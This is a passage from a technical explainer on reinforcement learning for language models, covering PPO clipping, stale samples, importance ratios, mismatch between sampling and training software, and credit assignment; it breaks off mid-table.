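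In 2026, the KL penalty is still standard in RLHF with a learned reward, but practice varies with verifiable rewards. Huang and colleagues find little consensus on core design choices, even among the leading open models. The Kimi team kept a KL term for stability. According to Huang and colleagues, its method in effect resets the reference to the latest policy in each round, so unlike InstructGPT's penalty, it restrains each update without tying the model to its starting point.

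## Clipped updates and samples from an older policy

Strictly, the policy gradient requires new responses after every weight update. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, note that standard GRPO systems almost never work this way. Generating text is slow, so developers make several updates with each batch. The later updates use *stale* samples, which were generated by an older version of the policy.

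Suppose the policy generates a large batch of responses and the learner splits it into 16 mini-batches, with one update for each. The first update uses fresh samples, but by the last update, the policy has changed 15 times since generating them.

*Asynchronous* systems also train on samples from an older policy, because they generate and train at the same time on different machines. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that a specialized library generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than a common training library did, which is a reason to run generation and training on separate hardware. Lambert adds that in a synchronous system, one very long answer can delay a whole batch.

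In an asynchronous system, a response grows stale while the model generates it and while it waits in a queue. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that a backlog of finished responses lengthens the wait without making the trainer faster. On maths problems with automatic checks, a system that discarded surplus responses, stalest first, matched synchronous training with 47% less GPU time. Generation and training can overlap without making samples stale, as in the strictly on-policy system described in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025).

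### PPO's clipped objective

The standard correction for stale samples is the importance ratio, which for a token $y_t$ after the partial response $s_t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.25, the ratio is 1.25. Weighting the token by this ratio corrects for the old policy sampling it less often than the current one would.

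PPO multiplies each token's advantage by this ratio but limits how much the learner can gain by changing the ratio. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of it. A common choice of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

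| Advantage | Ratio | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Up to $1+\varepsilon$ | Makes the token more likely |
| Positive | Above $1+\varepsilon$ | None |
| Negative | Down to $1-\varepsilon$ | Makes the token less likely |
| Negative | Below $1-\varepsilon$ | None |

The minimum makes the clip one-sided. With an advantage of 1 and a ratio of 1.3, the objective is $\min(1.3, 1.2) = 1.2$, a constant, so its gradient is zero. With a ratio of 0.7, the objective is $\min(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7$, and the gradient is not zero. The clip therefore never blocks an update that would raise the probability of a good token that has become less likely by mistake.

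The clip removes the incentive to move further, but it doesn't limit the size of any single step. At the first update on a batch, the two policies are the same, so every ratio is 1. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, point out that one large gradient can then move the policy far outside the range, and the clip can't bring it back. The clip also doesn't stop updates on other samples from changing the same probability, as happened in Moalla's Atari runs.

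### Rare tokens and loss of entropy

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token that starts at probability 0.20 stops gaining at 0.24, a rise of 0.04, while one that starts at 0.01 stops at 0.012, a rise of only 0.002. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches the upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts rare tokens.

Clipping can reduce the policy's entropy because rare tokens gain probability more slowly than common ones. As the policy's responses to a prompt become more alike, GRPO has less to learn from, since it relies on differences between responses.

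DAPO, the recipe that dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models, also raises the upper limit but not the lower one. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, the token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch. This small change compounds over many batches. If every batch pushes the token exactly to its limit, growing from 1% to 20% takes 17 batches with the old limit and 13 with the new one.

The lower limit helps preserve entropy, because it stops the learner from suppressing rare tokens that appeared in bad responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that raising the upper limit slowed or even reversed the loss of entropy, while loosening the lower limit worsened it. It also found that most of the tokens affected by the clip in the first ten steps of GRPO had low probabilities. *DLER* (2025) found this too, and reports that the tokens that hit the upper limit tended to appear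 where the model's next-token distribution had high entropy.

*POPE* (2026) gives another explanation of why a higher limit raises entropy. On hard problems, correct responses are rare, and a few updates aren't enough for the policy to learn them properly. Some of their tokens, such as "Wait" and "maybe", gain disproportionate probability, and the policy assigns less probability to what it would have written before. Some of the added entropy may therefore reflect incomplete learning rather than useful variety.

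The effect of the higher limit on accuracy is hard to isolate. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on automatically checked maths problems. Its average score on four maths tests was 49.05% with GRPO and 51.24% with DAPO. But DAPO also drops the KL penalty and skips prompts on which every response gets the same score, so the higher limit may account for only part of the gain.

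### One ratio per token or one per response

PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token. This corrects how often each token follows a given partial response, but the partial responses still come from the old policy. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) proves that the resulting error in the expected reward is at most

$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \varepsilon_t\Big)^2,$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage and $\varepsilon_t$ (unrelated to the clipping range) is the largest difference between the two policies' choices at position $t$. If that difference is at most $\alpha$ everywhere, this is the $2T^2\alpha^2 A_{\max}$ limit on the error of small policy steps. For $\alpha = 0.001$, it allows an error of half the largest advantage over 500 tokens and 50 times the largest advantage over 5,000. The second figure is too loose to guarantee anything.

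Multiplying all the token ratios together gives the ratio for the whole response, which corrects the partial responses too. The problem is variance. As in the earlier calculation, a ratio of 1.01 on each of 500 tokens multiplies to about 145. If a batch contains one response with a weight of 145 and seven with a weight of 1, its *effective sample size* is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{152^2}{145^2 + 7} \approx 1.1,$$

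so eight responses provide little more information than one.

Weights can be large even when the tokens don't all shift in the same direction. Suppose the logarithms of the token ratios vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For a 500-token response, the logarithm of the full ratio has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so weights three times too large or too small are common. For 5,000 tokens, the standard deviation is about 3.5, which corresponds to a factor of 34.

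*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that both kinds of ratio give unbiased gradients, but of different objectives. Only the full ratio gives the gradient of the reward the current policy would earn. Several methods fall between the two, and the table compares them on a 500-token response in which every token has a ratio of 1.01.

| Method | Weight | Bias | Variance |
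|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratios | 1.01 on every token | Ignores changes in the partial responses | Low |
| Full ratio | 145 on every token | None | Very high |
| Prefix ratio | From 1.01 on the first token to 145 on the last | Ignores changes in the rest of the response | High, but below the full ratio's |
| GSPO | 1.01 on the whole response | Greatly understates the correction | Low |
| Full ratio truncated at 2 | 2 on every token | Understates large corrections | Limited |

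*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes the prefix ratio, which is the product of the ratios for all tokens up to and including the current one. It gives an unbiased correction if the advantage is for that token alone. A score for the finished response doesn't quite meet that condition, because it also depends on later tokens, which were sampled from the old policy.

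Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips once for the whole response:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Mean ratios vary much less than single-token ratios, so GSPO needs very tight limits. Li's team used 0.9997 and 1.0004. The response in the table has a mean ratio of 1.01, so if its advantage is positive, GSPO discards all 500 tokens. *DCPO* (2025) found that GSPO discarded more than 11% of tokens on one model and more than 15% on another, far more than methods that clip token by token. The same limits also allow larger changes in the full ratio for longer responses. A mean ratio of 1.0004 corresponds to a full ratio of 1.22 over 500 tokens and 7.4 over 5,000.

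*Truncation* replaces any weight above a limit $C$ with $C$. This keeps any one sample from dominating the batch but adds some bias. Unlike PPO's clip, truncation keeps the gradient of every token and only limits its weight. CISPO, which truncates token ratios this way, averaged 54.44% in Li's tests, compared with 52.44% for GSPO. This suggests that clipping discards useful gradients, though one comparison isn't enough to establish it.

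### How much stale samples hurt

The most direct evidence from RLHF comes from Noukhovitch's team. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model, and judged the results with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, they generated $N$ mini-batches of responses from the policy, then made one update on each. They varied $N$ from 1 to 64 and kept the total number of updates at 256.

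With PPO, $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results, and the win rate fell as $N$ rose further. But the win rate plotted against distance from the starting model followed much the same curve for every value of $N$. Stale samples slowed the policy's progress along the curve without making its responses worse at a given distance. This is good evidence that staleness is not a main cause of overoptimization, at least for PPO on this task.

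PPO was the best method with fresh samples, but online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses sampled during training and ranked by the reward model, worked much better with old ones. It was the only method that learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Stale samples did less harm when the policy was larger, but the size of the reward model made no difference.

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained asynchronously on samples one update old and matched synchronous training at every model size they tried. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot about 40% faster, with no loss of quality as measured by GPT-4 evaluation.

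Li, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on maths problems in July 2026. Before each round of $N$ updates, they collected 256 prompts per update, so a larger $N$ made the samples older without reusing any. The table gives average accuracy after 1,600 updates.

| Method | $N = 4$ | $N = 8$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.05% | 49.14% | 48.58% |
| DAPO | 51.24% | 51.54% | 48.81% |
| GSPO | 52.44% | 50.12% | 49.03% |

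GRPO's score hardly dropped. DAPO and GSPO lost 2.4 and 3.4 points, which removed nearly all of their advantage over GRPO. The team didn't test $N = 1$, so the table doesn't show how moving from fresh samples to slightly stale ones affects scores.

The paper's own method randomly accepts most tokens as if the current policy had generated them and gives those tokens a weight of 1. It improved the averages by 1.1 to 3.9 points at $N = 4$ and by 1.2 to 4.1 points at $N = 16$. The gains were nearly the same even though the samples were older at $N = 16$, so the method probably doesn't work mainly by correcting for staleness.

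Sixteen updates per batch can be more harmful in other setups. In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with this many updates to train a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. Late in training, the gradients spiked and the reward collapsed. They attribute this to both staleness and numerical differences between the sampling and training software.

In asynchronous systems, older samples also tend to come from harder problems, because harder problems produce longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. In *DORA* (2026), fresh responses were correct 58.9% of the time and responses one update old 55.6%, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Difficulty therefore explains why the older samples were less often correct, but this comparison doesn't show how training on them affects the policy.

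Li, Ling and colleagues set different limits on how many updates old a sample could be. Higher limits slowed the first 400 steps of training, most clearly at a limit of eight.

The distance between two policies depends on both the number of updates separating them and the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The machines that generated responses received new weights every $S$ updates, and the learning rate was $\eta$. In the main experiments, runs were stable when $S\eta$ was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was at least $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$, so the highest stable learning rate roughly halved when $S$ doubled.

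The runs that collapsed did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$, regardless of the other settings. A lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a developer who stops after 300 updates at the lower rate might wrongly conclude that the run was stable. The times are approximate because the team could only detect a collapse when the generating machines received new weights. Most settings were run with one random seed, though three seeds gave the same times for the larger model at $S = 32$.

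Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a falling effective sample size predicts noisy gradients. Their method therefore lowers the learning rate automatically when a few responses dominate the batch. Together with a baseline designed for stale data, this adjustment kept training stable with samples 128 updates old.

### Whether the data or the loss is at fault

In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) changed the loss while keeping the delay the same. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school maths problems, and the sampler received new model weights only every 96 updates. With GRPO, accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. With truncated weights in the loss, it ended between 76% and 79%.

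The GRPO runs were supposed to use PPO's clip, but it never took effect. Just before each update, the training software recalculated the "old" probabilities with the learner's current weights. Since there was only one update per batch, every ratio of new to old probabilities was exactly 1, however outdated the sampler's weights were. The logs showed no clipping, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of stable training. The runs therefore show what happens without any correction for staleness, not how well clipping works.

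A second experiment by Pan separates the effect of old samples from that of repeated ones. On a smaller system, reward fell to zero in training with truncated weights and samples up to 32 updates old. The cause was a queue that supplied the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates. When every update got a new batch of the same age, the model reached 67% to 68% accuracy.

Tian and colleagues trained on much older data, making 1,024 updates on each large set of responses. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. The old samples evidently still contained useful information, but training could not use it safely with either range.

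The team traced the collapse to bad responses containing a token that had become extremely unlikely, with a ratio below 0.0001. Ignoring the tokens that came after it helped, but ignoring only the unlikely token did not. The bias of token-level ratios is extreme in these responses. Suppose a token with a ratio of 0.0001 comes before one with a ratio of 0.9. GRPO gives the second token a weight of 0.9, although the current policy would almost never write the text leading up to it. The prefix ratio, the product of the two, would be 0.00009.

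If a bad response contains such a token, their solution ignores the entire response. With this change, training on a few large sets of responses matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and was 1.5 times faster on average.

Ritter's team designed a loss for old data from the start. It begins with the best policy under a KL penalty, but uses the policy that wrote the samples as the reference. For that policy, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{old}})$ equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt, so the learner can fit the relation directly by minimising

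$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2, \qquad \hat V(x) = \beta \log \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt. If two of eight responses are correct and $\beta = 1$, then $\hat V$ is 0.36, and the loss is lowest when correct responses are 1.9 times as likely as before and wrong ones 0.7 times as likely. Old samples cause less trouble because these targets don't depend on the learner's current policy. The updates stop once the policy reaches these targets, whereas the policy gradient would keep changing the policy.

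On competition maths, this method beat GRPO even though it updated its sampler only every 50 steps and GRPO's samples were at most one update old. Its entropy didn't collapse, while GRPO's did. On coding problems, with delays of about 400 updates, it matched DeepCoder, a model trained with a version of GRPO, using about 200,000 samples to DeepCoder's 650,000. Neither comparison tests GRPO at the same delay, so they show that training on old data can work well, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the loss. The method also moves its KL reference with every new set of samples, which can help for other reasons.

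The loss and the learning rate seem to cause most of the collapses, since other losses and lower learning rates prevented them with samples just as old. But old samples contain few examples of what the current policy has only recently learned to write, and no loss can fix that. This fits the slower learning that Noukhovitch's and Li's teams observed even in runs that didn't collapse.

### When clipping matters

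Clipping did little in early RLHF with nearly fresh samples. Ahmadian's team found that it was active less than 5% of the time. With one update per batch, it has no effect. Removing it also made little difference in the July 2026 maths tests at four updates per batch, where GRPO's average fell from 49.05% to 48.13%. Failures in such runs probably have a cause other than clipping.

In long or asynchronous runs, the ratios move much further from 1, and the clipping limits can determine whether the policy stalls, collapses or keeps learning. Clipping still can't fix the bias that Tian's team found after very unlikely tokens. Pan recommends checking the ratio between the learner's probabilities and those the sampler recorded when it generated each response. If that ratio is far from 1 but the logs show no clipping, the clipping is probably applied to a ratio that compares the learner with itself.

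## When the sampling and training software disagree

Most systems generate responses with a specialized inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. Developers use a specialized engine because generation can take most of each training step; *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of about 80%. With separate engines, the learner's probabilities can differ from the sampler's even when both use the same weights. Researchers call this difference *training-inference mismatch*. It makes training off-policy even if the learner makes only one update per batch.

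### Where the differences come from

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The format has no 2.5, so 0.5 + 2 rounds down to 2. The order also matters in the finer formats that language models use, but the differences are smaller.

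The sampler generates tokens one at a time, while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. They also use different kernels (the low-level routines that run on the graphics processor), which add numbers in different orders. Even a single program may add numbers in a different order when it handles a different number of responses at once.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of a layer's many subnetworks ("experts"). If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the router picks. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two programs on responses to 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of the routers picked different experts, and 94% of tokens went through a different expert in at least one layer.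 The KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a smaller model without experts.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits the importance ratio into a part due to software and a part due to staleness. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.22 with the same weights, and an update raises this to 0.25. The full ratio of 1.25 is the product of a software ratio of 1.10 and a staleness ratio of 1.14. If the trainer recalculates the old probabilities itself, PPO's clip applies only to the staleness ratio.

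### How a small bias can grow

Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors might ruin a run. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. At some point in the text there are two possible tokens, and a single weight $\theta$ sets the trainer's probability of one of them, $p = \sigma(\theta)$. The sampler's probability of that token is $q$. The expected gradient is

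$$q\,(1-p) + (1-q)(-p) = q - p.$$

If the programs agree, this is zero. If the trainer's probability $p$ is 0.50 and the sampler's probability $q$ is 0.51, each update pushes $p$ towards $q$. This would do no harm if the sampler never changed, because $p$ would reach 0.51 and stop. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights, so if its rounding bias stays the same, $q$ rises too and the gap never closes. Marek and Ryabinin call this *drift*.

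Subtracting a baseline doesn't generally solve the problem, because the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged assumes that the tokens come from the policy being trained. GRPO's advantages average to zero over the responses to a prompt, but not over the continuations of every partial response. A promising partial response has a positive expected advantage, so drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler, while after a mistake it pushes the trainer away. A perfect value network would cancel drift on average by supplying the right baseline after each partial response.

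To test the explanation, Marek and Ryabinin added a fixed error to the sampler's weights and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic game. With rewards of 1 and 0, training was stable if the sampler's weights never changed, but these rewards gave the least stable runs when the sampler kept receiving the trainer's new weights. This is good evidence that updating the sampler affects stability, although the artificial error was larger than most real systems would produce.

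*Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also traces the damage to persistent bias. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, giving unlikely tokens 20% more weight made the mismatch grow during training, while random changes to token weights that averaged out did not. The mismatch also grew without deliberate interference, nearly doubling in this model but rising only 2% in a 7-billion-parameter model without experts.

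### Training with no mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes the most direct test of whether mismatch causes collapses. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the trainer. VeXact uses the trainer's model code, and its kernels add numbers in a fixed order regardless of batch size.

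With an ordinary sampler, most tokens had nearly the same probability under both programs, but some tokens in a batch could be about 2.7 times as likely under one as under the other. In one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely next token was a colon and a line break.

The team first used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping, so neither staleness nor clipping could affect the comparison. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths problems with either vLLM or VeXact as the sampler. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. Training was also much more stable with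 VeXact on a dense 1.7-billion-parameter model. Since only the sampling software differed, this is strong evidence that mismatch can cause a collapse by itself.

GRPO needs the old policy's probability for each token. The trainer can recalculate it, or the system can use the value the sampler recorded. The team tried both on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Sampler | Source of old probabilities | Training reward |
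|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same from either program | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recalculated by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Recorded by the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |

VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and in a test on a Llama model.

The usual warning signs can fail to reveal the problem. When the trainer recalculated the old probabilities, the KL divergence between the old and current policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. Both sets of probabilities came from the trainer, so comparing them could not show a disagreement with the sampler. The KL estimates rose when recorded probabilities were used instead. Pan's runs had a similar fault, in which the clipping ratio compared the learner with itself.

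Using the recorded probabilities corrects the denominator of the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the policy. In a separate check on school maths problems, the team measured how token probabilities changed over the first ten steps. With vLLM, 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way, meaning that a token with a positive advantage became less likely or one with a negative advantage became more likely. None did with VeXact. The check is too short to establish that these errors caused the later collapse, but it shows that mismatch can misdirect updates from the start of training.

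### Higher precision

Exactly matching kernels eliminate the disagreement, but they take a lot of engineering and tend to run more slowly. A simpler option is to use a more precise number format. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, which also uses 16 bits, the next number is about 1.001. FP16 gains this precision by covering a narrower range, so small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up first.

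Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that FP16 produced a mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller than BF16 did. They tested both formats on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100%. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, training was stable and reached about 99%. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, but made sampling nearly three times slower.

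Later results for FP16 are less encouraging. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained three mixture-of-experts models with three seeds each. FP16 raised average maths scores by less than 0.3 points over uncorrected training. None of the uncorrected models collapsed, so FP16 had less to fix, which suggests that mismatch doesn't ruin every run, at least over the lengths they tested.

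### Corrections to the loss

Developers can also leave the mismatch in place and correct for it. One correction weights each token by its software ratio, with the ratio capped, often at 2. Qiu's team used it when sampling from an 8-billion-parameter model in an 8-bit format, which made generation 10–20% faster. The correction kept accuracy close to that of the BF16 run, and accuracy dropped noticeably without it. In Qi's BF16 tests, however, this correction only delayed the collapse.

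A fixed limit on the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's mainly affects unlikely tokens. Suppose the trainer's odds for a token are twice the sampler's. If the trainer's probability is 0.1, the ratio is 1.9, but if it is 0.99, the ratio is only 1.01. Yu and colleagues instead limit the difference in odds, which limits the ratio more tightly for confident tokens. On their smallest model, this raised the average score to 34.8%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary truncation and 31.0% with no correction. When they lowered the ordinary limit to 1.13, the score fell to 8.9%, far below both the score with no correction and the 28.9% before training.

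Another option is to discard whole responses on which the programs disagree too much. In the GRPO experiments with VeXact, combining this with truncation brought the vLLM run close to the exact-match result. Selecting responses by the software ratio alone worked better than using a ratio that also included changes in the policy. Qi's team found that rejecting responses prevented collapse in BF16 too, but learning was slow and accuracy peaked at 95%.

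Marek and Ryabinin's own correction subtracts the drift. For each token, it calculates the average gradient of the log-probability under the sampler's distribution and subtracts it from the sampled token's gradient. With a heavily compressed sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model reached 30% training accuracy with this method, 12% with truncation and less than 5% with every other method tested. They also tested the effects of rounding errors and staleness separately. PPO's clip kept training stable when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but not when the sampler used 8-bit numbers. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularized Score Centering* that subtracting the drift can still fail when the learner moves far from the sampler, so they add a KL penalty to keep the two close.

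### Replaying the choice of experts

For mixture-of-experts models, Ma's team recorded which experts the sampler used and made the trainer use the same ones. This reduced the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer to 0.00075, close to the value for the model without experts. The table shows maths results for a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model with one update per batch.

| Method | Best average score | Collapse |
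|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 |
| GRPO with truncation | 66.2% | Step 105 |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8% | None in 180 steps |
| GRPO with both | 70.1% | None in 180 steps |

Replay slowed training by only 3.45%. It also prevented a collapse on software-engineering tasks, where the final score was 38.6% with replay and 31.8% without it. But Zheng and colleagues point out that replay changes the policy being trained, because the trainer might otherwise have chosen different experts. In their experiments, on-policy training was most stable with ordinary policy gradients and an importance-sampling correction. Training with several updates per batch required replay and clipping.

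### Whether the optimization is at fault

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is an optimization problem as well as a rounding problem. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, the mismatch rose sharply at around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. Gradients had also been growing, which they interpret as increasing noise. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch small with the same software. They suspect that noisy updates move the weights to regions where rounding errors have larger effects, but they did not test this directly.

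A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so the method uses a jump in average response length as a warning sign that the rate should be lowered. At about step 110, the average rose from around 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. Errors accumulate over longer responses, and the paper's upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length. The method halves the learning rate at regular intervals, each about 1.8 times the number of steps before the jump, until the rate reaches a tenth of its original value. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. The method also worked on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the factor of 1.8 is based on only these two models.

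Zhang's team also repeated the experiment in FP16. The run still collapsed, and the same learning-rate schedule stabilized it. This counts against Qi's claim that FP16 virtually eliminates the problem. FP16 leaves some mismatch, which could build up over a long run.

Lower learning rates may not prevent collapse permanently either. In Zhang's analysis, cutting the learning rate tenfold reduces the damage from random noise a hundredfold, but it reduces progress and the direct effect of a biased gradient only tenfold. If steady bias is the main cause, as Marek and Dong argue, a lower rate could mostly postpone the collapse, as it did in Song's asynchronous runs. Zhang's team replies that their low-rate run did not look like a slowed-down copy of the original.

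The two accounts are compatible. The software creates the initial bias, and repeated updates can amplify it. VeXact prevented collapse without a lower learning rate, and Zhang's schedule prevented it without making the sampling and training software match, so stopping either the bias or its amplification can be enough. No experiment here used an exact-match sampler in Zhang's training setup, so these results don't show whether that collapse required a mismatch.

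### What this means for RLHF

Some collapses that look like reinforcement learning's inherent instability come from disagreement between the sampling and training software. The feedback loop between the two resembles classical non-stationarity, because the trainer learns from a sampler that changes with it. But training was stable in the VeXact experiments even though the policy kept changing its own data and every token shared one final score, so neither difficulty was enough to cause those collapses.

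This evidence comes almost entirely from maths training with verifiable rewards, plus a few tests on software engineering and other agent tasks. None of these studies tested preference-based RLHF. The same mismatch can arise there, because it depends on the software and the weights, not on the source of the reward. Its effects may be smaller, because RLHF responses are often shorter and the KL penalty restrains the policy.

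Mismatch is also a poor explanation for overoptimization. In the VeXact comparison, the training reward itself fell, whereas in overoptimization it keeps rising.

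## How reinforcement learning assigns credit for delayed rewards

Credit assignment would be difficult even with fresh samples, matching software and a perfect reward. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described the problem using games such as chess. A win depends on a vast number of decisions, and the result alone doesn't show which deserve the credit. A machine could split the credit equally among them, but Minsky thought this could work only if the decisions were nearly independent, which limited such machines to easy problems.

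One of Minsky's examples was a learner that tried to write programs of 64 instructions each. Whenever a program worked, the learner made each of its instructions more likely to appear again. It solved a few very simple problems but took about 1,000 times as long as random guessing would have. Minsky explained that instructions work in groups, so rewarding them one by one makes little sense. He thought more highly of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could learn from every move. It compared its evaluation of a position with the evaluation it got by searching several moves ahead, and treated the difference as an error.

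In his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton (1984) studied a learner in which one part chose actions and another learned to judge, moment by moment, how well things were going. The policy and critic in PPO descend from these two parts.

### Delay, sparse rewards and irrelevant actions

Three difficulties in credit assignment often occur together but cause different problems. One is delay. A heating controller that gets a score every minute for the setting it chose an hour earlier receives frequent rewards, but all of them are delayed.

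Sparse reward is a different problem from delayed reward. If a learner gets a prize for opening a lock with a million possible combinations, the prize comes without delay, but almost every attempt earns nothing. This is mainly a problem of exploration, because there is no credit to assign until the learner finds the right combination.

Some actions have no effect on the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the agent's first move alone decides whether it succeeds. Any later action is optimal, even though it contributes nothing to the outcome.

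In RLHF, the reward comes after the last token, and many tokens hardly affect it. The reward is much less sparse than a pass-or-fail reward on hard problems, because a reward model gives every response a graded score. Responses to those hard problems can also be far longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical early RLHF response at about 500 tokens and reports an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a competition maths test.

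### Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors and then takes five more steps. The last step earns a reward of 1 if the agent chose the good door and 0 if it chose the bad one. Only the choice of door affects the reward, which arrives five steps later.

The agent keeps an estimate of the return for each of the six steps. The estimates start at zero, and each episode moves them halfway towards a target. The true value of choosing the good door is 1.

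*Monte Carlo* learning uses the actual return as the target. After one episode through the good door, the estimate for that choice is 0.5, and after two it is 0.75. The return is an unbiased sample of the true value, but it includes everything that happened afterwards. The method also raises the estimates for the five irrelevant actions by the same amount.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning updates each estimate toward the next reward plus the estimate for the next step, the bootstrapped target from the discussion of non-stationarity. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) contrasts this with conventional methods, which compare a prediction with the final outcome. With TD learning, only the last step's estimate changes in the first episode, to 0.5. In the second episode, the previous step's estimate rises to 0.25. Value moves back by one step per episode,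 so the good door gets no credit in the first five episodes and only $0.5^6$, or about 0.016, in the sixth.

*Eligibility traces* are a compromise between one-step TD learning and Monte Carlo. The learner keeps a fading record of the steps it has taken, and when a prediction turns out to be wrong, it corrects the estimates for all of them. The correction for a step $k$ places back is weighted by $\lambda^k$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD learning, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the prediction error at the end is applied to the door's estimate with a weight of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the first episode raises that estimate to about 0.30.

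| Episodes through the good door | Monte Carlo | One-step TD | Traces, $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
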